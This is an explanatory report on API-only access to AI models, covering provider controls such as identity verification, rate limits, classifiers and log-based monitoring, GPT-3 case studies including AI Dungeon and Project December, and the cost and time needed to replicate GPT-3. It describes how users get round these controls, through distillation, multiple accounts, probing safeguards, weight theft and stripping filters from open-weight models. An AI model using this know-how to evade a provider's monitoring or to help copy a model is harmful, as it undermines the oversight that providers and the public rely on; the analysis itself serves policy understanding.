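# API-only access to AI models: how it slows replication and lets a developer control use

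## What API-only access is and why computing costs protect it

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to an AI model on the provider's computers and receive its answers. Under API-only access, outsiders can use a model through the API or the provider's own apps, but they cannot obtain its weights, a very large file of numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight models.

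OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 only through an API in 2020, partly to fund its research and partly because, as it later told a US government agency, API access made it easier to respond to misuse (OpenAI, 2024). Most of the strongest models have since been released in a similar way. API-only access lets a developer set rules, monitor what customers do and cut them off. The value of that control depends on how long customers have no equally good alternative, which depends heavily on how much such a model costs to build.

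### The path of a request

Suppose a company sells a homework app, and a student types a chemistry question into it. The app sends the question to the provider along with a key that identifies the company's account.

By then the provider may already have checked who the company is. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a customer who wants certain models or features may have to show a physical government-issued ID, take a selfie, and give a business's registered name, address and tax number. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Staff do not overrule a failed check, but the applicant keeps whatever access they had before.

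The company has also agreed to terms, which can serve the provider's commercial interests as well as public safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricts the use of Claude to develop competing AI models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists this rule among the grounds for refusing a request. The later steps on the path make the rule enforceable by letting Anthropic see what customers are doing.

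OpenAI also caps the number of requests and tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's input and output) that an organisation can send per minute or per day. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists preventing abuse, keeping access fair and managing server load as the reasons. The caps usually rise as a customer spends more, and so does the monthly usage limit. A customer who has paid $5 can use up to $100 a month, and one who has paid $1,000 can use up to $200,000. The limits therefore restrain a newcomer much more than a well-funded customer. Because OpenAI counts usage by organisation and project, anyone able to open many organisations could multiply their allowance. The rule that a person may verify only once presumably helps prevent this.

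If the request is within its limits, software checks it for risk, usually with a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such sorting for requests to GPT-5. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and they cover everything that goes into the model, including files and web search results. A document that the student attached could trigger one even if the question is harmless. Anthropic's grounds for refusal include cyber and biological harm, as well as two that protect the model itself: help with building a competing model, and attempts to extract the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer and that providers now often hide. Anthropic charges for refusals on these two grounds, and on biology, even when the customer receives no text, to disrupt large-scale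 attempts to get round its safeguards. It acknowledges that innocent machine-learning work can also be flagged as help with a competing model.

If a request passes the provider's checks, the model answers it using the provider's chips. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. The provider can also check the model's output. When OpenAI suspects a user, it may withhold the answer until further checks finish, and the user sees nothing if the answer fails them. Anthropic can stop an answer midway. Its customers can have a different Claude model take over a refused request, and for about an hour afterwards Anthropic's servers may send the rest of that conversation directly to that model.

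A developer may keep a copy of an answer after sending it. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Customers with sensitive data can apply for an exemption called Zero Data Retention, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default stores no conversation content unless a feature needs it. However, it requires 30 days' retention for some models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and may keep conversations that its automated systems flag for up to two years. When customers reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the retained data stays with Amazon, so Anthropic probably knows less about how they use its model.

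Logs matter because a single request often reveals little. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, such as when someone repeatedly probes the safeguards or spreads the work over several accounts. Its existing checks for no-retention customers looked at each interaction separately. That August, OpenAI previewed an automated check across related requests, which it has since added to its documentation. The check shows OpenAI's staff the type of suspected risk but not the underlying text.

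If the student's chemistry questions start to look dangerous, OpenAI's response depends on whether the company that made the app attaches a stable code for each end user, as OpenAI recommends. If it does, OpenAI can block just this student, though it says it cannot currently unblock anyone. If it doesn't, repeated high-risk requests lead to an error and a warning email, and if they continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the whole company's access to GPT-5.

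The same mechanisms support vetted access, in which a provider gives extra capability or looser safeguards only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval applies to a specific person or service, project, and model, and knowing the model's name is not enough to use it.

Even a customer who has broken no rules depends on the provider's willingness to keep a model running. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview version. It can move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 11 June 2026 it announced that GPT-5 and an older model, o3, would shut down on 11 December. Versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) will shut down at the same time.

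None of these controls apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model. The student's question then goes to a computer that the app's maker owns or rents, which sends back the answer. The model's developer cannot ask for an ID, count or read the requests, or retire the copy. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see what people do with the model. Whoever runs the model can also switch off any filters that come with the download.

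As an example, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyber operations. Had the weights been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. The company sells access to its models, so one would expect it to favour this argument, but public weights would have this effect whatever its motive. It is harder to judge how much the hackers lost, since that depends on what other models they could use.

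### A file and a tool

*Structured Access*, a 2022 book chapter that Toby Shevlane wrote at the University of Oxford, gives the fullest early account of API-only access. It starts from the idea that a model is both information and a tool. The information is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. Combined with the right computer, the file becomes a tool that can write essays or sort social media posts. A developer can therefore let people use the tool while keeping the file, much as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms without giving them the building. Laboratories that print DNA to order similarly sell the printing and screen the orders.

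Shevlane argued that deciding which information to publish and which to withhold could not work for know-how, because no amount of disclosure lets a user do only good things. Researchers worried about misuse had mostly taken this approach. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could then either get no text or find substitute code online and get anything the model could produce. Published information is also hard to govern because the publisher cannot take it back and recipients can share it.

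API-only access avoids both problems. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short summary of the chapter, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects become clear only when it is too late to reverse them. A developer that has kept the model file can still withdraw or narrow access if the effects turn out badly.

He divides the developer's measures into two groups. One is use controls, which are rules and technical limits on who may use a model, for what and how much. Some are built into the model, and others are part of the procedure for getting access. A developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis. The second option is available only to a developer that controls access to the model.

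The other group, which he calls modification and reproduction controls (“reproduction controls” for short), stops users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. These controls include keeping the weights and training code secret, defending the servers against theft, and limiting how many queries a customer can make.

Shevlane's central argument is that controls on use fail without controls on modifying and reproducing the model. If a developer carefully trains a model to be safe but then publishes the weights, code and data, a user can retrain it to learn what the developer left out. With enough computing power, a user can also repeat the whole training with different data, or with an objective that no longer penalises unsafe behaviour. If the developer instead relies on vetting its customers, anyone who reproduces the model can give it to people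 the developer turned away.

Shevlane discusses several proposals for letting people download a model while limiting what they can do with it, such as weights that work only with a secret key and networks built to break down when someone fine-tunes them. He thinks all of these would be hard to enforce on hardware that the user owns. In the cloud, the user has no copy to tamper with, and a developer can even offer fine-tuning as a service and vet each change.

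One objection to API-only access is that it concentrates power in a few companies with products to sell. Shevlane replies, using a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, that people who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like but no power over how anyone else uses it. He adds that wide availability does not always favour the weak, since an employee cannot use a worker-surveillance system on the boss. These are fair points about open release, but they do not show that a company should set the rules, and he does not claim that they do. He proposes placing the developer's decisions under wider governance, for example through state rules like those that stop shops selling alcohol to minors. In 2022 this was a proposal, and the developer held the power in practice.

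### What the training bill adds

In this report, replication means another party producing a model of comparable ability, either by training one from scratch or by copying. Secrecy prevents others from copying the model file, but they can still try to train their own from scratch, and the main obstacle to that is cost.

Most of that bill is for computing. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The most demanding training runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In 2024, OpenAI estimated that highly capable models require resources worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Shevlane had earlier described academics as falling behind industry because they lacked computing resources.

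The cost of training a frontier model has also risen steeply. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that, at cloud rental prices, the cost of training the most compute-intensive models of their time has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.1. At that rate, the cost rises about 39-fold in four years, or between 19-fold and 92-fold at the ends of the interval. Rental prices are simple to work with but are a less accurate measure of what a developer that owns its chips spends, so the growth rate is more useful here than any single dollar figure.

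This trend describes the cost of keeping up with the leaders. Matching one particular model gets cheaper over time, because its capabilities stay fixed while chips improve and training methods spread. OpenAI expected that today's frontier capabilities "will eventually proliferate widely" for these reasons. The cost of training therefore delays replication. The length of that delay is the replication lag, the time between an API-only model's release and the availability of a comparable model that others can run themselves.

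A developer pays to train a model before anyone can use it, while inference costs money with every request, whether the model is open or closed. A provider recovers the inference cost through its prices, and a person who has downloaded the weights pays for the hardware directly. A large model needs expensive servers, so publishing its weights does not let everyone run it on a laptop. But anyone who obtains the weights avoids the training cost entirely, and a small group that wants answers only for itself needs a tiny fraction of the computing capacity of a provider with millions of users.

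Keeping a model's weights secret protects its developer only if the model was also expensive to train, because competitors will soon build equally good models if training is cheap. A high training cost doesn't protect the developer if the weights are public, since users can then get the model for free.

### How the barrier erodes

The most straightforward way around API-only access is to train a comparable model from scratch. Another developer can raise the money to do this, or wait until training costs less. This breaks none of the first developer's rules, and the first developer can do little to prevent it except keep its methods secret.

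Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a shortcut to replication. The copier pays for access, collects a large number of answers and trains a model on them. Shevlane recommended query quotas against this in 2022, calling it model stealing. The identity checks and hidden reasoning traces of 2026 also help to counter it, but attempts continue. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reported distillation of their models in 2025 and 2026. The copier still needs a model to train and the computing power to train it, so distillation reduces the cost of replication but does not eliminate it.

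If a model's weights are stolen or leaked, whoever obtains them avoids the cost of training the model. This is also the hardest loss to repair, because the developer cannot recall the file and anyone who has it can pass it on. Cybersecurity is the main defence, and one serious failure may be enough to expose the weights.

Finally, a competitor may pay to train a comparable model and then publish the weights, making it available to everyone. This can happen even if the first developer's security is perfect and its customers are honest, because screening and bans on its own servers don't affect the competitor's decision.

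In that last situation the first developer still fully controls its own model and can go on checking IDs, refusing requests and closing accounts. But it no longer controls the capability, meaning what people can do with a model of that quality, wherever they get it. The two kinds of control are easy to confuse while only one company has such a model, because users it refuses can't get the capability anywhere else. Once there are alternatives, a ban may still slow users down or leave them with a somewhat worse answer, but the student whom OpenAI has blocked can put the same chemistry question to a downloaded model without OpenAI knowing.

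## GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021: how OpenAI approved, watched and ended uses

OpenAI first tried many of these controls on GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. If the text contains an English phrase with its French translation and then a second English phrase, GPT-3 will usually supply the missing French. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers, notes that it could also answer trivia questions, correct grammar and write fake news articles that readers generally could not tell from real ones. OpenAI began offering GPT-3, its first commercial product, to selected customers in June 2020.

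### Why OpenAI kept the weights

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for launching an API instead of releasing the weights: the API would help fund its work, it would let OpenAI respond to misuse, and it might let small firms use the models. OpenAI said the models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights.

The running cost explains why most customers would want an API, but not why OpenAI should be the only provider, since a cloud company could have run published weights and rented out access to small firms. The other two reasons do explain that, and both seem to have mattered inside the company. One employee told Shevlane that the API began around January 2020 as an internal tool for trying out large models. Colleagues then realised that it might be good enough to sell, and that selling it would help relations with Microsoft, which had invested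 $1 billion in 2019. Another employee connected the API to "unfinished business from GPT-2".

OpenAI had taken a different approach with its previous model, GPT-2, which it released in stages. In February 2019 it announced the model but shared only smaller, weaker versions because it worried about uses such as disinformation. It released larger versions over the following months while studying how people used them. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI concluded that there was "no strong evidence" of misuse and published the full model at the end of the year. Some critics had called the delay a publicity stunt, and others said it hurt scientists who could not afford to replicate the work.

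In GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI could choose only which size of model to publish and when, and it lost control of each version once it was out. Restricting model size was also a crude way to limit harm because, as Shevlane points out, the smaller versions were worse at almost everything, not just at fake news. Meanwhile, other people, including an undergraduate, were building their own copies, since GPT-2's methods were not new and the computing cost was not prohibitive. GPT-3 was much harder to copy because it took over 100 times as much computing to train.

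### Getting approved

A developer who wanted to use GPT-3 first joined a waiting list, and OpenAI vetted applicants by hand. Anyone who then built an application had to pass a production review before releasing it to the public. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported this kind of use, how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and what the developer would do about misuse.

OpenAI considered an application especially easy to misuse if it let people produce large amounts of text from any prompt. A developer could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, restricting who could use the application, filtering the text, or limiting its length and subject.

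OpenAI sorted uses into three groups: those it treated as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage; those it forbade, such as spam; and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. It would end access for uses that caused or were meant to cause physical, emotional or psychological harm, including harassment and radicalisation. It would also end access if an application had too few safeguards against misuse by its users, which made developers responsible for what their customers typed.

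OpenAI did not want anyone to build a chatbot that would talk about anything, but its documentation suggested that one restricted to mathematics would probably be acceptable. Shevlane explains that a developer could restrict a chatbot this way by having the application add each user's question to the end of a fixed template. The template contains a few mathematical questions with their answers, followed by a question about a presidential election that the chatbot declines to answer. GPT-3 continues the pattern, so it should decline other questions unrelated to mathematics. Every prompt passes through OpenAI's servers, so the company could in theory notice if the developer later dropped the template.

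OpenAI also set quotas and rate limits and capped the length of each output. It required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content. VentureBeat reported that by March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications. OpenAI's staff could have read only a tiny part of that, so most monitoring had to rely on software.

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI ended the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting at once. OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards had made this possible, and that it still reviewed applications before launch and monitored them afterwards. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* reported that OpenAI did not reply when asked how closely it would examine each application. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little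 bit more open* (2021) interpreted the change as a sign that OpenAI believed it could monitor GPT-3 well enough to let more people use it.

The announcement came with a list of prohibited content, including hate, harassment, malware, political campaigning and spam. OpenAI also prohibited adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. It said it intended to allow more of it as its filters improved.

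### What OpenAI learned about misuse

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Much of this misuse was unexpected. OpenAI's early rules and detection tools concentrated on threats such as misleading political content, because research before the launch had identified influence operations as a risk. The company also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and with users who role-played racist fantasies.

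OpenAI originally capped the length of outputs because people had written long misleading articles for earlier influence operations. In a pilot study of longer texts, it found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke its rules. Staff came to think that short posts spreading or boosting misleading content might be the greater risk. They also admitted that they had been slower to act on some misuse when they had no clear policy about it.

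The figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not break it down and could count only the people it caught. OpenAI's admissions of error are more informative. They support its claim that an API makes it easier to respond to misuse, since OpenAI could study how people used GPT-3 and relax a rule that did not work. Until it did, honest customers had to follow a limit that prevented little misuse.

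### AI Dungeon

In AI Dungeon, a text adventure game made by the Utah startup Latitude, a player types what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 using GPT-2 and moved it to GPT-3 in July 2020. Although the game was about as open-ended as an application could be, OpenAI advertised it as an example of what the technology could do. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI also excused Latitude from the filters that most customers had to use.

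OpenAI said that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some AI Dungeon players were typing words that led the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. But in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it learned of such stories in early 2021 and itself raised the matter with OpenAI. Latitude had certainly known of the problem for some time, since players had reported it from the game's early months and staff had already banned some people for it. It is less clear which company started the discussions that led to the new rules.

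OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit this material. Latitude says it agreed with the decision but objected to having to either build its own filter in very little time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. One player, who had found a security flaw that exposed every story, later analysed 188,000 adventures and found that 31% included words that suggested explicit content. A word search is a rough measure, but the result suggests that a general filter on sexual content would have disrupted a large part of the game.

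Latitude believed that OpenAI might shut it down, so it rushed out its own filter. Utah Business reported that the company began testing the filter on 26 April without telling players. Some players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning. The first version also banned people automatically. Latitude later acknowledged that some of those bans were mistakes, but it has not said how many players it wrongly banned. In some cases the model had written the offending text itself. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on stories that included unsafe material. After removing those stories, it found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe text.

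Players also lost privacy. To satisfy OpenAI, Latitude had its staff read flagged stories, including private ones, until August 2021. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* reports that OpenAI also sent samples of players' text to a supplier for labelling, to help it detect sexual content involving children. A contractor further down the chain posted about 100 excerpts on the anonymous message board 4chan in May that year. Latitude says it neither knew about this sharing nor agreed to it. It was slow to tell players, partly on its lawyers' advice and partly because OpenAI insisted on approving its public statements.

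In August the two companies agreed that when a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* notes that these models responded more slowly but allowed more freedom and produced fewer false alarms. Latitude kept its own ban on sexual content involving children, so it used its own models mainly to avoid OpenAI's wider restrictions. It later moved to another main provider. Under its current rules, AI Dungeon still tries to stop the model from writing sexual content involving children, but staff do not review private single-player stories or punish players for them.

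### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, ran a website called Project December where people could talk to chatbots. He had made several, including a friendly character called Samantha, and users could create others by writing a short description and a sample line of speech. An account cost $5. Rohrer passed the cost of the model on to customers by limiting how long each chatbot lasted, and one that ran on GPT-3 used up a customer's credit six times as fast as one on GPT-2.

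In September 2020 a Canadian named Joshua Barbeau used the site to imitate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died in 2012. The San Francisco Chronicle told his story the following summer, as Newshub's *Man creates $5 AI bot to chat with dead fiancee* (2021) recounts, and the site became popular. Rohrer then asked OpenAI for more capacity. He told the podcast DevNews that Project December had existed only by "flying under OpenAI's radar". If so, the production review had failed to stop an unapproved application for most of a year, and OpenAI noticed it because the usage cap forced Rohrer to ask for more.

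OpenAI acknowledged that some people had found the service valuable but told Rohrer that it broke the rules in many ways. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Rohrer could keep the service open only if he stopped users from making their own chatbots, filtered sensitive topics, and monitored conversations for toxic language. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that OpenAI feared people would train racist or overtly sexual bots. Rohrer said the company also worried that users might follow a chatbot's advice on suicide or on how to vote.

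Rohrer refused to add the monitoring that OpenAI wanted. He considered it a gross violation of his users' privacy and thought that adults should be able to say what they liked to a machine. His refusal could protect them only in part, because every message to GPT-3 already passed through OpenAI's servers. The monitoring would have added a second layer of surveillance, run by Rohrer himself.

On 1 September 2021 Rohrer posted an email from OpenAI ending his access and told the chatbot Samantha that it would shut down the next morning. Ten days later he claimed that OpenAI was searching all customers' prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched. Gadgets 360 (2021) reported the claim, but no evidence has appeared beyond Rohrer's word. OpenAI could have run such a search, because it could scan the text going into the model.

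Project December kept running at first, because Rohrer still had GPT-2 and had already connected GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. The chatbots were less convincing on these models, and he eventually retired Samantha. Users lost the better versions of characters they had made, including one person who had built about 125. Barbeau had stopped talking to his imitation of Pereira before the cutoff, but Pereira's sister had already wondered whether someone who lost access to such a chatbot might have to grieve a second time.

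It is hard to say whether OpenAI prevented any harm here. It had plausible reasons to worry about an unmonitored chatbot that could play any character for a lonely or suicidal person. But its reported concerns were mostly about what might happen, whereas in AI Dungeon it had found users producing the content it wanted to stop.

### The power to decide

Both cases support the objection that API-only access concentrates power in model developers. OpenAI wrote the rules, looked for violations, judged them and chose the penalty. It could also make exceptions, as it did for Latitude's AI Dungeon, which it had used in its marketing. The game went without the usual filters until the spring of 2021, and Latitude negotiated a compromise by August. Rohrer lost access to GPT-3 within weeks of his site becoming famous. The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, since Latitude agreed to monitor its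 users and Rohrer would not, but neither Latitude nor Rohrer could take the dispute to anyone except OpenAI.

Shevlane would put such decisions under outside governance. Besides government rules, he mentions that independent civil society bodies could set standards for who gets which capabilities, and that a shared platform could host models from many developers and employ experts to decide on access.

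For AI Dungeon, an outside body would probably have made much the same demand about sexual content involving children. But it could have improved how the companies carried out the demand by giving Latitude more time, offering wrongly banned players an appeal, and restricting what OpenAI could pass to contractors. Regulation would not have solved everything, since Latitude's lawyers had told it to finish reporting the leak under European data protection law before informing players, advice that Latitude later called unnecessary.

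Project December would have been a harder case for a regulator, because reasonable people disagree about whether a company should let someone use a chatbot to imitate a dead partner, or talk to one without monitoring. A regulator might have reached the same decision as OpenAI, but it could have heard from users such as Barbeau and would not have had a product's reputation to protect.

Shevlane distinguishes two meanings of "democratising" AI: letting many people use it, and letting them decide together how it should be used. He argues that open release serves the first but can undermine the second, because downloading a model gives a person no power over how others use it. The AI Dungeon case supports his argument. If Latitude had held GPT-3's weights, neither OpenAI nor the players who objected could have made it act against sexual stories about children. Players would still have been subject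 to whatever rules Latitude chose.

The argument works less well for Rohrer, who wanted to run his own chatbot without OpenAI's permission, not to govern anyone else's. Published weights would have let him do so. Models that OpenAI did not control helped a one-man studio and a startup against a much larger supplier. They let Latitude escape filters it found too broad and kept Project December going for a while after the cutoff. Shevlane's doubt that wide availability favours the weak may be justified for surveillance software, but these two cases count against it.

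This help was limited by the quality of the models either developer could run without OpenAI. Rohrer considered GPT-3 the most powerful text model available, and Meta's OPT-175B, built to match it, did not appear until 2022.

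## GPT-3 from 2020 to 2022: what replication cost and how long it took

Latitude and Rohrer switched to weaker models in 2021 because nobody had yet published the weights of a model as good as GPT-3. Other companies had such models by then. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished one within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but it did not announce the model for another year and never released the weights.

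The most detailed study of this period is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Developers rarely publish what they spend, so most of his figures are estimates. He usually gives a best guess and a 90% interval, a range he thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

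### Matching GPT-3 and sharing the match

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. It had delayed publication, by about four months according to Cottier's low-confidence guess. DeepMind finished training its own model, Gopher, in December 2020. Cottier considers it uncontroversial that Gopher was better than GPT-3, but people outside DeepMind could not use it, and most did not know it existed until December 2021.

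The South Korean internet company Naver announced a large model in May 2021. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup that had raised about $34.5 million, announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August and sold access to it through an API. This gave GPT-3's customers a second supplier, which could also set its own rules. Cottier counted nine models of roughly GPT-3's scale built before Meta's OPT-175B, none of which had widely available weights.

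EleutherAI, founded to replicate GPT-3, took the opposite approach and published what it made. The group's own history, *EleutherAI* (2022), lists GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B among its work from 2021. GPT-J-6B, the model that kept Project December running, has 6 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights), while GPT-3 has 175 billion. In February 2022 EleutherAI announced a model with 20 billion. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) called it the largest model of its type with public weights that they knew of. Anyone could download it, but it performed clearly worse than GPT-3.

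Meta's OPT-175B followed in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained that researchers could not properly study models available only through APIs, and described their model as comparable to GPT-3. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Applicants apparently needed at least one relevant publication, so a game designer like Rohrer probably would not have qualified. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (200 to 3,000) might qualify.

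BLOOM, released in July 2022, was the first comparable model that anyone could download. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, led the project with volunteers from universities and industry, and French public research agencies contributed about €3 million of computing. A month later Tsinghua University announced GLM-130B, which Cottier thought was probably better than GPT-3. The university described the weights as public in its announcement, but in October people still had to fill in an application form to get them.

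| Model | Developer | Announced | Access to the weights in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | Not published |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | Not published |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 (trained by December 2020) | Not published |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (weaker than GPT-3) | EleutherAI | February 2022 | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Approved researchers |
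| BLOOM | Hugging Face and partners | July 2022 | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | On application |

OpenAI therefore had the only known model of this quality for about a year, but roughly two years passed before an outsider could run a comparable one without a provider's permission. This roughly two-year period is the replication lag, and it determined how long OpenAI's refusals could constrain someone like Rohrer.

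Even two years may be too short an estimate. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which only just met Cottier's limit for a successful replication, a limit he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. Readers then told him that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse in practice, and he replied that if he were starting again he would probably not count it as a success. In November 2022 he was 90% confident that no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and available for immediate download.

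OpenAI had also kept working on GPT-3, and one reader pointed out that the 2022 version was very different from the 2020 version. Meta compared OPT-175B largely with the results OpenAI had published in 2020, so a customer who wanted an equivalent of the model OpenAI was selling in 2022 would have had to wait even longer.

### Why the second model cost less

Rethink Priorities gives these estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, with 90% intervals in brackets:

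| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing for the whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Before the final training run, which produces the finished model, a team runs experiments and makes failed attempts. Cottier had little direct evidence of what these cost, so he assumed that a whole project uses two to five times as much computing as its final run. He based this on his own intuition and one researcher's opinion, so the project totals are less reliable than the figures for the final runs.

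By his best guesses, the cost of the final training run fell by a factor of about seven in two years. Better chips account for much of the drop. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 of NVIDIA's V100 chips, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). Meta used NVIDIA's newer A100. The two chips cost about the same to rent in 2022, but the A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations a second and the V100 only 125 trillion. The A100 also has up to 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 for the V100, so a large model fits on fewer chips.

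Cottier multiplied the A100's gain in speed by its gain in memory to estimate an advantage of up to six times, but the two gains probably do not multiply so neatly. He later added a factor he had left out of the study, utilisation, which is the share of a chip's top speed that a team actually achieves. Reported utilisation was 21% for GPT-3 and 47% for OPT-175B, though Cottier warned that teams may measure it in different ways. A chip that is 2.5 times as fast and has 2.2 times the utilisation does about 5.6 times as much work per hour, which explains most of the sevenfold fall without counting memory separately.

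Some of the improvement in utilisation probably came from open software. Training a model of this size means splitting it across hundreds or thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. OpenAI did not publish the software it used for this, but NVIDIA published Megatron-LM and Microsoft published DeepSpeed. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM used both tools, and Meta used Megatron-LM. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the tools were frustrating to work with but that he was glad to have them.

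OpenAI protected GPT-3's model file well against copying, but its paper also helped imitators by disclosing the model's hyperparameters. These are the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of text. Poor settings can ruin an expensive run, and finding good ones takes many smaller runs. Cottier's *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that disclosing them saves an imitator between 1% and 20% of the computing needed. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings, which Cottier thinks shortened its project by about a month.

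Zhang and colleagues reported that OPT-175B's carbon footprint was one-seventh of GPT-3's. This only weakly supports the estimated fall in cost, because emissions also depend on how a data centre gets its electricity.

### Counting the operations

The amount of calculation needed to train a model like GPT-3 is easy to estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each token that the model reads during training passes through every parameter. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was:

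6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Training GPT-3 would take about 14 days on 10,000 V100 chips running at 21% of their top speed. With only 100 chips, it would take almost four years.

In March 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been using their computing inefficiently. Its researchers trained a few hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Lower is better. They then fitted a formula to the results, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built with it. *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* sets it out, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

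loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The next term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the last shrinks as it is trained on more text. For GPT-3, these two terms are about 0.06 and 0.25, giving a total loss of 2.00. OpenAI had trained a very large model on too little text.

Cottier used the formula to find the cheapest way to reach the same loss. The answer was a model with only 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. The two terms are then about 0.14 and 0.17, which again gives a total of 2.00, and the training compute is:

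6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP

This is a third of what OpenAI used. He estimated that, at 2022 prices, the final run would cost about $290,000 ($120,000 to $780,000) for a developer with its own chips, or $960,000 ($380,000 to $2.6 million) for one renting them from a cloud provider without a discount. The smaller model would also be cheaper to run.

Two models with the same loss can still differ in how well they answer questions or write code. But DeepMind's Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher with the same amount of computing, which suggests the law is at least roughly right. Meta had finished training OPT-175B in January, too early to use the law.

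Cottier estimated that training EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B took 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. He describes this as "roughly 3x" GPT-3's compute, but by his own figures it is about 30%. It is also nearly 90% of the compute needed to match GPT-3 using the Chinchilla method. If the estimate is right, EleutherAI had almost enough compute by early 2022 but lacked the method and a large enough collection of text. Elsewhere he gives a lower figure of 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would be about half of what the group needed.

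### What a newcomer would have had to spend

Cottier also built a simple model of how much money a team would need to replicate GPT-3 at its original size, depending on the team's skill. One A100 GPU running at top speed would take about 280,000 hours to train GPT-3. At Google Cloud's price of $2.93 an hour, that would cost about $820,000.

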